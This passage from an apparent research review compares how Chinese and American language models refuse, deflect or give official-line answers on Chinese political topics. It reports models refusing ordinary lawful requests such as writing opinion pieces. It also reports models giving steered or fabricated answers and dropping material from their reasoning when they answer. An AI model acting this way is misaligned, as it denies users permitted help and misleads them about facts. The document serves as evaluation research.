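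For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the result of repeated runs 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. The models' responses were most consistent on plainly harmful requests and least consistent on borderline ones, particularly requests for copyrighted text. Larsen did not test political questions. A derivative that has partly lost its parent's content controls may well have many borderline cases, which would make single answers especially unreliable for the models of most interest here.

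Pan and Xu asked each of their questions in 100 separate conversations. This gives precise rates for those 145 questions, but it does not turn them into 14,500 independent ones. Miller separates the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance = (V + W/K) / n

V is the variation between questions, W is the variation between repeated answers to the same question, K is the number of answers per question, and n is the number of questions. Repeating questions reduces only the variance that comes from W. In Miller's example, where questions are spread evenly from easy to hard, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance, and further repetition can never remove more than two-thirds of the original variance. After a few repetitions, a researcher gains more by writing new questions than by repeating old ones.

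Lowering the temperature to zero makes answers more consistent, but Miller advises against it unless that setting is the one under study. Suppose a parent model refuses a question in 60 per cent of runs at its normal temperature and its derivative refuses in 40 per cent. If the first word determines whether a model refuses, then at temperature zero the parent would always refuse and the derivative never would, because each model picks its more likely option. A control that had only weakened would therefore appear to have been removed.

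### Scoring refusals and steered answers

The easiest way to score answers is to search for phrases that usually accompany a refusal. Ito and Takaguchi's word list also matched full answers that opened cautiously. Pan and Xu reduced this problem by combining keywords with a 100-character length limit. Keywords also miss deflections. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, deflections made up 23 per cent of the Chinese-language political answers but only 2 per cent of the English ones. Counting only refusals would therefore make the models look more open in Chinese than they are.

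Most steered answers contain no refusal phrase, so word lists miss them. Pan and Xu checked answers against the facts and found three kinds of steered answer. Some disputed the question, as when a model replied that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point, as when a model described internet regulation without mentioning censorship. Others contained made-up facts, as when a model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

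Most researchers now use a judge model to score such answers, because reading thousands by hand takes too long. Frank checked several judges against a human rater on 96 answers from an experiment on altered models, using eight categories that included accurate, partly factual, evasive and garbled. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human on 54 per cent of answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 57 per cent. When Frank merged the categories into three (confabulated, not confabulated and refused), agreement rose to between 87 and 90 per cent.

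Most of the disagreement was about evasion. Gemini labelled 43 answers as evasive in the way Chinese officials are, and the human agreed on only 14. The human found about 15 such answers in total, so Gemini missed almost none but counted nearly three times as many. The human classed most of the 29 disputed answers as partly factual, vague or accurate.

Subtracting to get the referent gap may not remove this kind of error. If a judge treats a vague answer about Xinjiang as political evasion but a vague answer about Japanese internment as merely vague, only the Chinese score rises, which inflates the gap. Agreement also varied by subject. The judges and the human nearly always agreed on answers about Tiananmen but often disagreed on answers about the Uyghurs.

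Human coders also disagree. Frank had two people code 128 Chinese-language answers and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 1.0 for refusals, 0.79 for propaganda, 0.68 for accuracy and 0.40 for evasion. Researchers can therefore trust counts of refusals much more than counts of evasive answers, whoever does the scoring.

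Judges do better on simpler decisions. Quelle and colleagues used a judge to decide whether a social media post preserved or strengthened a claim, and it agreed with human labels 92.3 per cent of the time. The choice of judge still affects results for plain refusals. Larsen found that Llama changed its response on 32 per cent of requests when one judge scored the answers and 27 per cent when another scored the same answers.

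Some judge models also refuse to classify answers about Chinese politics. Frank found this in a test of 20 models from seven developers. Dropping the answers that a judge refuses to score is likely to remove the most sensitive cases from the results.

### Forced answers

Researchers can avoid some of these scoring problems by making the model answer yes or no, or rate its agreement on a scale. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses a five-point scale because the numbers are easy to compare across conditions. It adds free-text answers because models, like people in surveys, may tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Researchers can detect this tendency by asking about both a claim and its opposite. Such a model would seem critical of Beijing if asked whether China violates human rights, and favourable if asked whether China respects them.

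The answer format can change which model appears most biased. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a Mistral model was the most biased of three when it had to choose from fixed options and the least biased when it wrote freely. Format has also affected results in tests about China. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation company Vals AI, found that forcing yes or no answers changed the results, sometimes substantially. With forced answers, the models also reasoned more often about which answer was expected. Free text is closer to ordinary use, so it is the better basis for claims about what users will see.

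When models answer in free text, it is unclear where a refusal belongs on a scale of opinion. Ozerov's scale runs from −1, least favourable to China, to +1, most favourable, and readers of the results can count a refusal as 0, count it as +1 or exclude it. Suppose a model gives 45 critical answers (−1) and 15 favourable ones (+1), and refuses 40 questions. Its average is −0.5 if refusals are excluded, −0.3 if they count as 0, and +0.1 if they count as +1, so the same answers can make the model look critical of China or mildly favourable. Reporting refusals separately from the slant of actual answers avoids this ambiguity.

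### Whose standard counts as neutral

Critics can object that these tests treat Western views as neutral and measure how far Chinese models depart from them. Ozerov's definition of a "pro-China lean" gives this objection some support. It covers agreement with official positions, support for government authority, and positive descriptions of the Chinese government "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". A model could score as biased for preferring order to free speech, although many people hold that view independently of censorship. The judges can reflect the same assumptions, and those in Frank's reliability test all came from American companies.

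The objection is strongest for questions about values. There is no documented answer to whether a strong state is better than a divided one, and a model trained mostly on Chinese text may reflect opinions common in that text. The objection is much weaker where the record is clear. Pan and Xu scored accuracy by checking whether an answer contained certain key facts. An answer about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested, and one about *1984* had to identify it as a novel by George Orwell. An assessor can check these points without holding any view on how China should be governed. Ozerov also used factual questions, alongside opinion-based and normative ones.

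Some claims combine a fact with disputed wording. The China-critical set that Quelle and colleagues used includes the violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests, which is a documented event, and the statement that Taiwan is "a de facto independent nation". Taiwan does govern itself, but the word "nation" is part of the political dispute. A model that declines to promote the statement may do so because of the fact or because of the word. Testing a separate claim about who collects taxes and commands the army in Taiwan would show which of the two is the reason.

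The referent gap in refusals depends less on the assessor's politics than a slant score does, because it measures only whether a model answers a prompt about one place but refuses one about another. Someone still has to judge whether the two prompts are comparable.

A model may fail a factual test because it never learned the facts, not because of political control. Pan and Xu found that between 6 and 10 per cent of the non-Chinese models' answers missed the key facts completely, compared with about 22 per cent of DeepSeek's, so only the excess over the other models points to political control. The test also passes any answer that includes the key facts, whatever else it contains. A model could report that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested, present the charges against her as proven, and still count as accurate.

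## Which subjects and requests are refused

Chinese models answer many questions about China. Whether they refuse depends on the subject, what the user asks the model to do, and which company built it.

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models their 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o date from 2025, and the other seven models from 2023.

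The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals. BaiChuan's were the shortest, at 172 characters on average. BaiChuan also refused most often, but DeepSeek looks the most restricted when judged by errors. BaiChuan missed the key facts completely in only 8.3 per cent of its answers, about the same as the American models and well below DeepSeek.

These differences may come partly from the training data and not only from censorship of the models. The Chinese government has censored the domestic internet for decades, so a model trained on Chinese text may know little about protests and dissidents. If that were the whole explanation, most of the gap between Chinese and American models should disappear when the questions are in English. Models did refuse more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than that gap.

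The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions, which cover matters such as regulations and top leaders. This is evidence against explaining the gap by Chinese developers having fewer resources or different customers, since either should affect bland questions as much as sensitive ones. It is weaker evidence against an effect of training text, because the subjects that people in China are allowed to discuss are also the ones that Chinese websites cover well.

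ChatGLM refused least of the four Chinese models and is the only one based on a version released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. This difference is consistent with an effect of regulation, but it comes from a single model, whose academic origins may also explain it. Pan and Xu used the models' APIs, so filters on those services may have caused some of the refusals.

Some refused questions have no obvious political content. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

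### The same request in different places

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* tests how models respond to requests for help with political activity. Its main comparison uses four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

The researchers first compared total refusals, but the result was inconclusive. They matched 58 requests for help with authoritarian abuses, such as rigging elections, with 58 non-political requests of similar severity, such as hacking. The Chinese models refused 88.8 per cent of the political requests and all of the non-political ones. The American models refused 64.7 per cent of the political requests and 94.3 per cent of the non-political ones. The gap between the Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests.

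With only eight models, the difference could easily be due to chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of them give a difference at least this large (p = 0.243). The result also depends on GPT-4o and Gemini, which refused far fewer of the political requests than the other American models. Without those two, the difference is −0.9 points. These requests are also a poor test of Chinese political control, because American developers have reason to make their models refuse to help with repression too.

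The study's second experiment compares each model with itself. In every prompt, an ordinary citizen asks for help with lawful, peaceful activity concerning a government policy. The researchers varied three things:

- The activity takes place in Chinese cities, in cities in a foreign democracy or in invented towns such as Kingsport and Fairhaven.
- The user wants either to organise other people, for example in a petition, strike or public meeting, or to write an opinion piece alone.
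- The user either supports or opposes the government's policy.

These choices give 12 combinations. The researchers wrote each one for 18 policy topics, such as minimum wages and press registration, which makes 216 prompts. They also tried two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The refusal rates in English, in per cent, were:

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place | Organising (all places) | Writing alone (all places) |
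|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| Four American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

The Chinese models' referent gap, the difference between their refusal rates for China and for foreign countries, is about 62 percentage points. They refuse requests about foreign and invented places at similar rates, so the gap reflects something about China in particular. Kimi, for instance, supplied a plan when asked to help with a petition in a Canadian city, but referred the user to official channels when the same petition was set in Chinese cities. AI models scored the answers, but human coders who checked a sample of 480 found a similar gap, with refusal rates of 77 per cent for China and 22 per cent for foreign countries.

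The American models also have a gap, of 23 points. Nearly all the requests they refused were to organise people in China, and the published estimates imply that they refused about two-thirds of requests to organise against Chinese government policy. The study does not establish why, but the models may have learned to avoid helping with something that could get the user arrested. The Chinese models' 62-point gap is about 39 points larger than the American one, and that difference is a better measure of what distinguishes the Chinese models than the full 62 points.

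The study is also of limited use for understanding derivatives, because it tested the main Chinese models through hosted services and counted the services' own blocks as refusals. Its results therefore can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the filters. The open-weight results average Qwen2.5-7B with Llama. If Llama has no gap, Qwen2.5-7B's gap would be 29 points, half that of the hosted Qwen3.8 Max.

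### Organising and criticism

Across all three kinds of place, the Chinese models' refusal rates rose both when the user wanted to organise others and when the user opposed the government:

| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | 23.6 per cent | 41.7 per cent |
| Organising others | 53.7 per cent | 65.7 per cent |

Refusals rose by 27.1 points on average when a request involved organising people, and by 15.0 points when it opposed the government. The models even refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government.

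These averages combine requests about China with requests about other places. The models refused 86.1 per cent of the requests about China. Half of those requests asked only for help writing an opinion piece, and the models must have refused at least 72 per cent of that half, even if they refused every request about organising. Organising can therefore have raised the refusal rate for China by at most 28 points. For foreign and invented places, the same calculation gives a rise of at least 27 points.

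The models refused most requests for political help concerning China, whether or not they involved organising people. They were also more reluctant to help organise people in other countries than to give other political help there. The researchers reasoned that organising should have the strongest effect on refusals for China, because a protest in Wuhan, unlike one in Lyon, could threaten the Chinese government, but the figures do not support this.

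The average also combines four models that behave quite differently:

| Model | Refusals, China (per cent) | Refusals, foreign (per cent) | Referent gap (points) | Effect of organising (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 90.3 | 11.1 | 79 | −2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7 | 11.1 | 74 | +19 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8 | 12.5 | 58 | +42 |
| Doubao | 98.6 | 61.1 | 38 | +49 |

DeepSeek has the largest gap between its refusal rates for Chinese and foreign requests, and organising had no effect on how often it refused. Organising had the largest effect on Doubao, nearly all of it in foreign requests, because Doubao refused almost every Chinese request whether or not it involved organising. Doubao is the strictest of the four models, but it has the smallest gap because it also refused most foreign requests, so the gap alone is a misleading measure of strictness.

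It is also unclear how much of the organising effect is political. For 12 prompts about non-political activities, such as a charity book drive, organising raised the Chinese models' refusals by 8 points. The effect was about 19 points larger for political activities. That difference is statistically significant if the calculation treats the topics as the sample (p = 0.037), but not if it allows for variation between the four models (p = 0.26).

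The models seem to refuse ordinary criticism even when they recognise that it is not mobilisation. When the researchers asked DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, the three models correctly labelled criticism by a lone writer as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time. Doubao refused to classify 85 per cent of requests to organise people in China, but almost none of the others.

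All these results come from English prompts, except the classification test, which was in Chinese. When the researchers repeated the main experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising was almost the same, but the referent gap fell from 62 points to 18. This was partly because the models deflected more, often with heavily qualified answers that gave only some of the help requested. Counting those answers as refusals raises the gap to 32 points, about half the English figure. In either language, users can often get round a refusal by rewording the request.

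### Tiananmen and Taiwan

A model may refuse to discuss one sensitive subject and give the official Chinese position on another. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) ran Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from its weights, so no service filter was involved. Ko asked it 27 questions, mostly about Taiwan, with a few on the events of 1989, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Xi Jinping. Each question was asked three times each in Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English.

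Of the model's 243 answers, 26 were refusals, and 23 of those were among the 27 answers about Tiananmen in 1989. The other four answers on 1989 gave the official account. Only three of the 216 answers on other subjects were refusals. The answers on Taiwan mostly followed Beijing's position, but a count of refusals alone would make the model look almost unrestricted on that subject. These results come from one model, compressed to very low numerical precision to fit on a single graphics card, and only three of the questions concerned 1989.

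Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, had published an earlier test of 17 hosted models in February 2026. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* uses ten prompts, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in Traditional Chinese and English. An answer passes if it acknowledges Taiwan's self-government, does not evade the question and contains none of a list of phrases associated with Beijing's claims. The six Chinese models scored as follows:

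| Model | Passed in Chinese (of 10) | Passed in English (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 |

The ten American models passed between five and ten prompts in each language. France's Mistral Large 3 also scored low, passing four in Chinese and three in English. Every Chinese model failed by the paper's standard, which required passing all ten prompts in both languages. Only two of the 17 models met it.

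With ten prompts, the test can detect large differences between models but provides little evidence about differences between languages. The paper reports language bias in 15 models, but in its results the score or the set of passing answers differs between languages in only 12. It also suggests that DeepSeek Chat's lower score in English reflects deliberate propaganda for foreign audiences, based on four prompts that passed in Chinese and failed in English. The paper gives p = 0.046 for this difference, using an approximation that is unreliable for so few prompts. An exact test gives p = 0.125, so the difference could well be due to chance.

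Because the test uses a list of forbidden phrases, an answer can also fail for reporting Beijing's claim or even for denying it. Ko acknowledges this in the later paper, where similar rules failed the models closest to Taiwan's official position, mostly for this reason. In that paper, models also leaned more towards Beijing when the question was in Simplified characters, which the first test did not use.

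### Named people

Many of the questions that Pan and Xu asked concern dissidents such as Liu Xiaobo. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) studied far more people and measured how favourably models described them. In late 2024 they asked 19 models, four of them Chinese, to describe 3,991 politically relevant people. They then gave each description back to the model that wrote it, in a new conversation, and asked it to rate on a five-point scale how positively the description portrayed the person. The first prompt did not mention opinions, so the descriptions should resemble what an ordinary user would get.

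The researchers compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English. The people the Chinese models rated much lower than the American models did were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those they rated much higher were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because the models differed in both prompt language and country of origin, the comparison cannot show how much each factor contributed to the differences in ratings.

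The Chinese models also differed from one another when prompted in Chinese. Baidu's model was more favourable to people associated with central planning, while Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the domestic market and Alibaba for an international one.

These results provide little evidence about refusals. The researchers filtered out descriptions that did not match the person's Wikipedia summary, which would probably have removed most refusals. They also included only people with Wikipedia entries in all six official UN languages, which leaves out lesser-known dissidents.

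### Claims critical of China

A model that will describe a sensitive event may still decline to write something critical about it. In the social media test by Quelle and colleagues, ten of the 19 models had compliance rates that differed by 10 percentage points or less between uncontroversial claims and factual claims critical of China. The one Chinese model among the ten, Zhipu AI's GLM 5.2, complied with 99 per cent of the uncontroversial prompts and 92 per cent of the critical ones.

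The other three Chinese models had the largest gaps in the test, at 55 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 64 for Kimi K3 (partly because Moonshot's API blocked some prompts) and 78 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The two DeepSeek models complied equally often with uncontroversial prompts, but V4 Flash complied with only 18 per cent of the critical ones, less than half V4 Pro's rate. A result for one DeepSeek model therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another, even within the same generation.

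The main part of the benchmark uses harmful claims from media and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, excluding any that a fact-check had rated true. V4 Flash wrote posts promoting these claims 67 per cent of the time. It was far more willing to spread them than to state documented criticisms of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. General caution about political posts cannot explain this difference.

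GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, had almost no gap on this kind of request. It also complied with 76 per cent of the harmful claims, so the gap is small partly because the model tends to write whatever the user supplies. Because the test supplies the critical claim, it does not show whether GLM would include the same facts if asked about Tiananmen without them.

### Comparison with censorship on Chinese social media

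Researchers have long debated whether Chinese censorship aims mainly to suppress criticism or to prevent people from acting together. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) argued for the second view in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, and the experiment on organising is based on their theory. They downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them, and checked later which had disappeared.

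Researchers studying Chinese censorship identified 87 bursts of online discussion, traced each to an event, and compared the share of posts removed during the burst with the share removed at other times. The removal rate rose by an average of 27 percentage points for events linked to protests or other collective action, but fell by 1 point for government policies and by 4 for other news. During the protest-related events, censors removed posts that supported the government as well as posts that criticised it. They also heavily censored a false rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation from Fukushima, which had nothing to do with the government but had sent crowds to the shops. The exceptions to this pattern were pornography and criticism of the censors themselves, which censors removed even without any link to collective action.

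Later work has both supported and questioned this account. King, Pan and Roberts followed it with a randomised experiment in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*. *Dilemma of Criticism* accepts that the evidence for the theory is strong but argues that the theory cannot explain every censorship decision. In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) re-examined the claim that censors tolerate criticism.

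The models' refusals match the theory in some respects. On average, asking for help with organising raised refusals more than opposing the government did, and a request to organise could be refused even if it supported the government. Qwen's refusals of requests about 1989 also fit, because the theory covers any discussion of a collective action event, even by someone who is not calling for a protest.

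The theory does not explain why Chinese models refused at least 72 per cent of requests for help with an opinion piece about Chinese policies such as minimum wages or pensions. In 2011, social media censors removed discussion of government policy no more often during a burst of discussion than at other times. The theory also does not explain why DeepSeek refused these requests about as often as requests to organise. The models seem to apply a broader rule than the censors did and treat political activity in China as itself a reason to refuse.

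*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* suggests that this breadth may come from the developers' incentives. A government can learn about corruption and failed policies from public criticism, so it has a reason to leave some criticism online. A developer gains nothing from that information and risks punishment if its model writes something forbidden, so refusing too much is the safer mistake. China's cap on unnecessary refusals does little to prevent this, because the rules don't require companies to include requests for help with a critical opinion piece among their test questions.

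The study cannot confirm this explanation because it examined the models' behaviour, not the developers' decisions. Training text and general safety training could also have broadened the refusals. The comparison with social media is weak because the posts date from 2011, before Xi Jinping became leader. If Chinese censors have since become less tolerant of criticism, the models may be closer to current practice than to what King and colleagues recorded.

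## Answers that follow the official line

A refusal rate measures only how often a model declines to answer, so it misses answers that repeat the official line. Suppose one model refuses 5 of 20 questions about China and answers the other 15 accurately, while another gives the official account for all 20. The first has a refusal rate of 25 per cent and the second has a rate of zero, but a user would learn more from the first. Users are also more likely to look elsewhere after a refusal than after a fluent official answer.

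Early reports on DeepSeek mostly described refusals. By February 2026, two new reports described answers favourable to Beijing, according to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026). US officials have scored Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 separately on whether they engaged with a question and on how closely their answers matched Beijing's talking points, according to a government memo described in The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*.

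### Slant in nine open-weight models

For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank gave nine open-weight models 16 Chinese-language prompts, one accusatory and one provocative on each of eight topics. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each answer from 1 (established facts and several perspectives) to 5 (government talking points and denial of established facts). The average scores exclude refusals, which Frank counted separately.

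| Model | Developer | Refusals (of 16) | Average slant (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 4 | 4.83 |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | OpenBMB | 0 | 4.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 1 | 4.33 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | Zhipu AI | 4 | 3.75 |
| R1 distilled, 7B | DeepSeek | 2 | 3.54 |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 4 | 1.83 |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu AI | 3 | 1.08 |

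All nine models scored about 1 on matched prompts about other countries, so the high scores are specific to prompts about China. If the models were ranked by refusals alone, Microsoft's model would look as restricted as Qwen3-8B, and the two Qwen3.5 models would look completely open. Zhipu's two models have the same architecture but nearly opposite results, so the developer's name does not reliably predict a model's score either. GLM-Z1 had extra training in reasoning, but Frank did not test whether that caused the difference.

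Human coders read Chinese-language answers from four of the models. Their results, in per cent, broadly support the judge's ranking:

| Model | Accurate | Official framing | Evasive | Refused | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 94 | 12 | 0 | 22 |
| R1 distilled, 7B | 0 | 78 | 41 | 0 | 34 |
| Phi-4-mini | 34 | 9 | 59 | 0 | 19 |
| GLM-4-9B | 88 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 0 |

An answer could fall into more than one category, so the rows can add up to more than 100. The coders found no outright refusals from Phi-4-mini, although the automated count above was four. They classed most of its answers as evasive, so whether an answer counts as a refusal or an evasion depends partly on the scorer.

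These percentages rest on less evidence than 32 answers per model suggests. Half of the answers came from the unaltered model and half from a version in which Frank had suppressed an unrelated internal feature as a check. Across the models, each half contained 29 official-framing answers out of 64, so the second half adds little information. If the sample is effectively 16 prompts, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for official framing runs from about 72 to 99 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0 to 19 per cent for GLM-4-9B. The difference between those two models is therefore well supported, though neither rate is precise. The prompts were also hostile in tone, and neutral questions might draw less defensive answers.

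### Refusal and slant across Qwen versions

The four Qwen models Frank tested span three generations. Qwen2.5 (September 2024) refused one of the 16 prompts, Qwen3 refused four, and the two Qwen3.5 models (February 2026) refused none. Average slant rose with each generation, from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to the maximum of 5. Frank concludes that slant has replaced refusal as the main form of control in this family.

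The evidence for a trend is weak. Refusals rose before they fell, and an exact test gives p = 0.10 for a drop from four refusals to none on 16 prompts. Two answers from Qwen3.5-9B were short stock replies that the judge also tagged as refusal-like. Slant had little room to rise because Qwen2.5 was already near the top of the scale. Frank did not check the perfect scores against human ratings. The later Qwen3.8-Flash-Next still refused most of the time when Ko asked it about Tiananmen in 1989.

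Larger samples come from vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine open-weight models, seven of them Chinese. They showed each model 200 images on ten political subjects and asked in Chinese and English what it could see. With further tests using altered images or no image, they collected 21,708 answers. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each answer refused and, separately, whether it advanced the Chinese government's account. The results for the four Qwen models, each based on 2,412 answers, were:

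| Model | Refusals (per cent) | Official framing (per cent) | Median length of other answers (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0 | 4.8 | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0 | 21.4 | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6 | 33.0 | 806 |

Official-line framing increased with each model generation, while refusals fell overall but rose in the last generation. A rank test for the trend in framing gives p = 0.083, the lowest two-sided value possible with four generations. Because the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05, the researchers treat the pattern as descriptive.

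Across all nine models, about three-quarters of the steered answers replaced the sensitive subject with something harmless. A model might describe the tanks on Chang'an Avenue in 1989 as a military parade, or a detention facility in Xinjiang as a vocational training centre. A keyword search that caught 73 per cent of refusals found only 4.6 per cent of the steered answers.

Yang and colleagues think changes in post-training are a likely reason for the shift, but better image recognition could also have contributed. A model that does not recognise a photograph of a dissident cannot give the official view of that person. The researchers tested 52 subjects twice, once with an image and once by asking the model to introduce the subject by name. Across all models, official framing appeared in 9.8 per cent of answers with an image and 36.5 per cent of answers with a name. If newer Qwen models recognise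 more images, their framing rate would rise even if their treatment of each subject stayed the same. Comparing the generations on the named subjects alone would help separate the two explanations.

The models also differ in size and architecture, and the later ones give answers about four times as long. A longer answer has more room for an official phrase, and in this test one such phrase can be enough to count the whole answer as steered.

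The judge's errors probably made the framing rates too low. Three human experts labelled a sample of 200 answers. Their majority label matched 86 per cent of the judge's positive labels, but the judge found only 44 per cent of the answers that most of the experts considered steered. If those figures held for the whole collection, the overall framing rate would be about 21 per cent instead of 10.9. Gemini erred in the opposite direction in Frank's study. The experts also disagreed with one another fairly often about framing, so their majority view is an uncertain standard.

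The choice of judge also affects the comparison between countries. With Claude as judge, Chinese models produced official framing 3.2 times as often as the two non-Chinese models, but the ratio was 1.6 with either GPT-5.5 or the human majority as judge. The gap was concentrated on sensitive images, where the rates based on Claude's labels were 18.4 per cent for Chinese models and 5.9 per cent for the others. On less sensitive images, such as the standard portrait of Mao, the rates were 3.5 and 0.4 per cent. With only two non-Chinese models, the overall difference between the groups is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

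### Other evaluations and their standards

CAISI's 2025 evaluation found misleading official talking points in only 12 per cent of DeepSeek V3.1's Chinese answers, while Frank's coders found official framing in 78 per cent of the Chinese answers from the small distilled R1.

The two results are compatible because they concern different models, and Frank used hostile prompts and counted an answer's framing even when its facts were right. CAISI's comparison with American models is closer to the other studies. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), CAISI found that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. That is somewhat larger than the 1.6- to 3.2-fold difference in the image study.

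CAISI later evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and compared its "CCP alignment score" with those of GPT-5 and models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, also found official Chinese messages in roughly a third of Kimi's answers about other countries and a quarter of DeepSeek's. Tests limited to Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xinjiang would miss those answers.

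A stricter standard produces much higher failure rates. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and judged only 17 to 41 per cent of their answers balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). The other answers include refusals and deflections as well as official doctrine, so their share does not measure slant alone.

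NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news, tested how consumer chatbots respond to false claims favourable to China. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western ones. Most of the difference came from the Chinese chatbots declining to respond. Service filters may have caused many of those failures, so the result provides little evidence about the models' weights.

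### Material missing from DeepSeek-R1's answers

A steered answer may omit the sensitive part of a subject without saying anything false. Such omissions are hard to measure because a researcher has to decide what the answer should have contained. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so one way to identify omissions is to compare the reasoning with the answer.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, applied this method to DeepSeek-R1. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China, and asked the model to comment on each as a social issue in China. They sent the requests in Chinese through DeepSeek's API in February and March 2025. Only 12 topics (1.9 per cent) led to a hard block. The API returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for four and an empty reply for eight.

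For the remaining 634 topics, the researchers split the name of the topic into words and looked for those words in the reasoning and in the answer. They then calculated:

relevance score = (topic words in the answer / topic words in the reasoning) × 100

If four words from the topic's name appeared in the reasoning and only one in the answer, the score would be 25. In 72 cases, or about 11 per cent, the score was zero, meaning that the reasoning mentioned at least one of the words but the answer contained none.

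Most of these 72 cases involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Zero scores were more common for specific events than for general issues. The combined rate of blocks and zero scores was highest for law enforcement, politics and history, and neither occurred for technology or the rural environment.

For comparison, the researchers used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the Nord Stream pipeline leak and global warming, and none scored zero. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because if 11 per cent of such topics normally scored zero, a sample of 20 would still contain none about 9 per cent of the time. Comparing the full range of scores gives stronger evidence. The sensitive topics scored significantly lower both for events (p = 0.001) and for general issues (p = 0.029). However, the comparison topics were not matched to the Chinese ones,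 and many were world-famous events that are easy to discuss by name.

The score can also misclassify individual answers. An answer that discusses a protest under another name would score zero, while one that names the protest and then repeats the police account could score 100. So the 72 cases may include some harmless changes of wording, and they leave out many answers that may have been steered.

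In a second test to identify the missing content, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's text as the answer R1 should have written. On general issues, R1's answers used the word "government" less often than V3's text for 77 topics and more often for 29. They used "innovation" more often for 49 topics and less often for 17. The researchers interpret the more frequent use of "innovation" as a trace of propaganda, because the word is common in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily.

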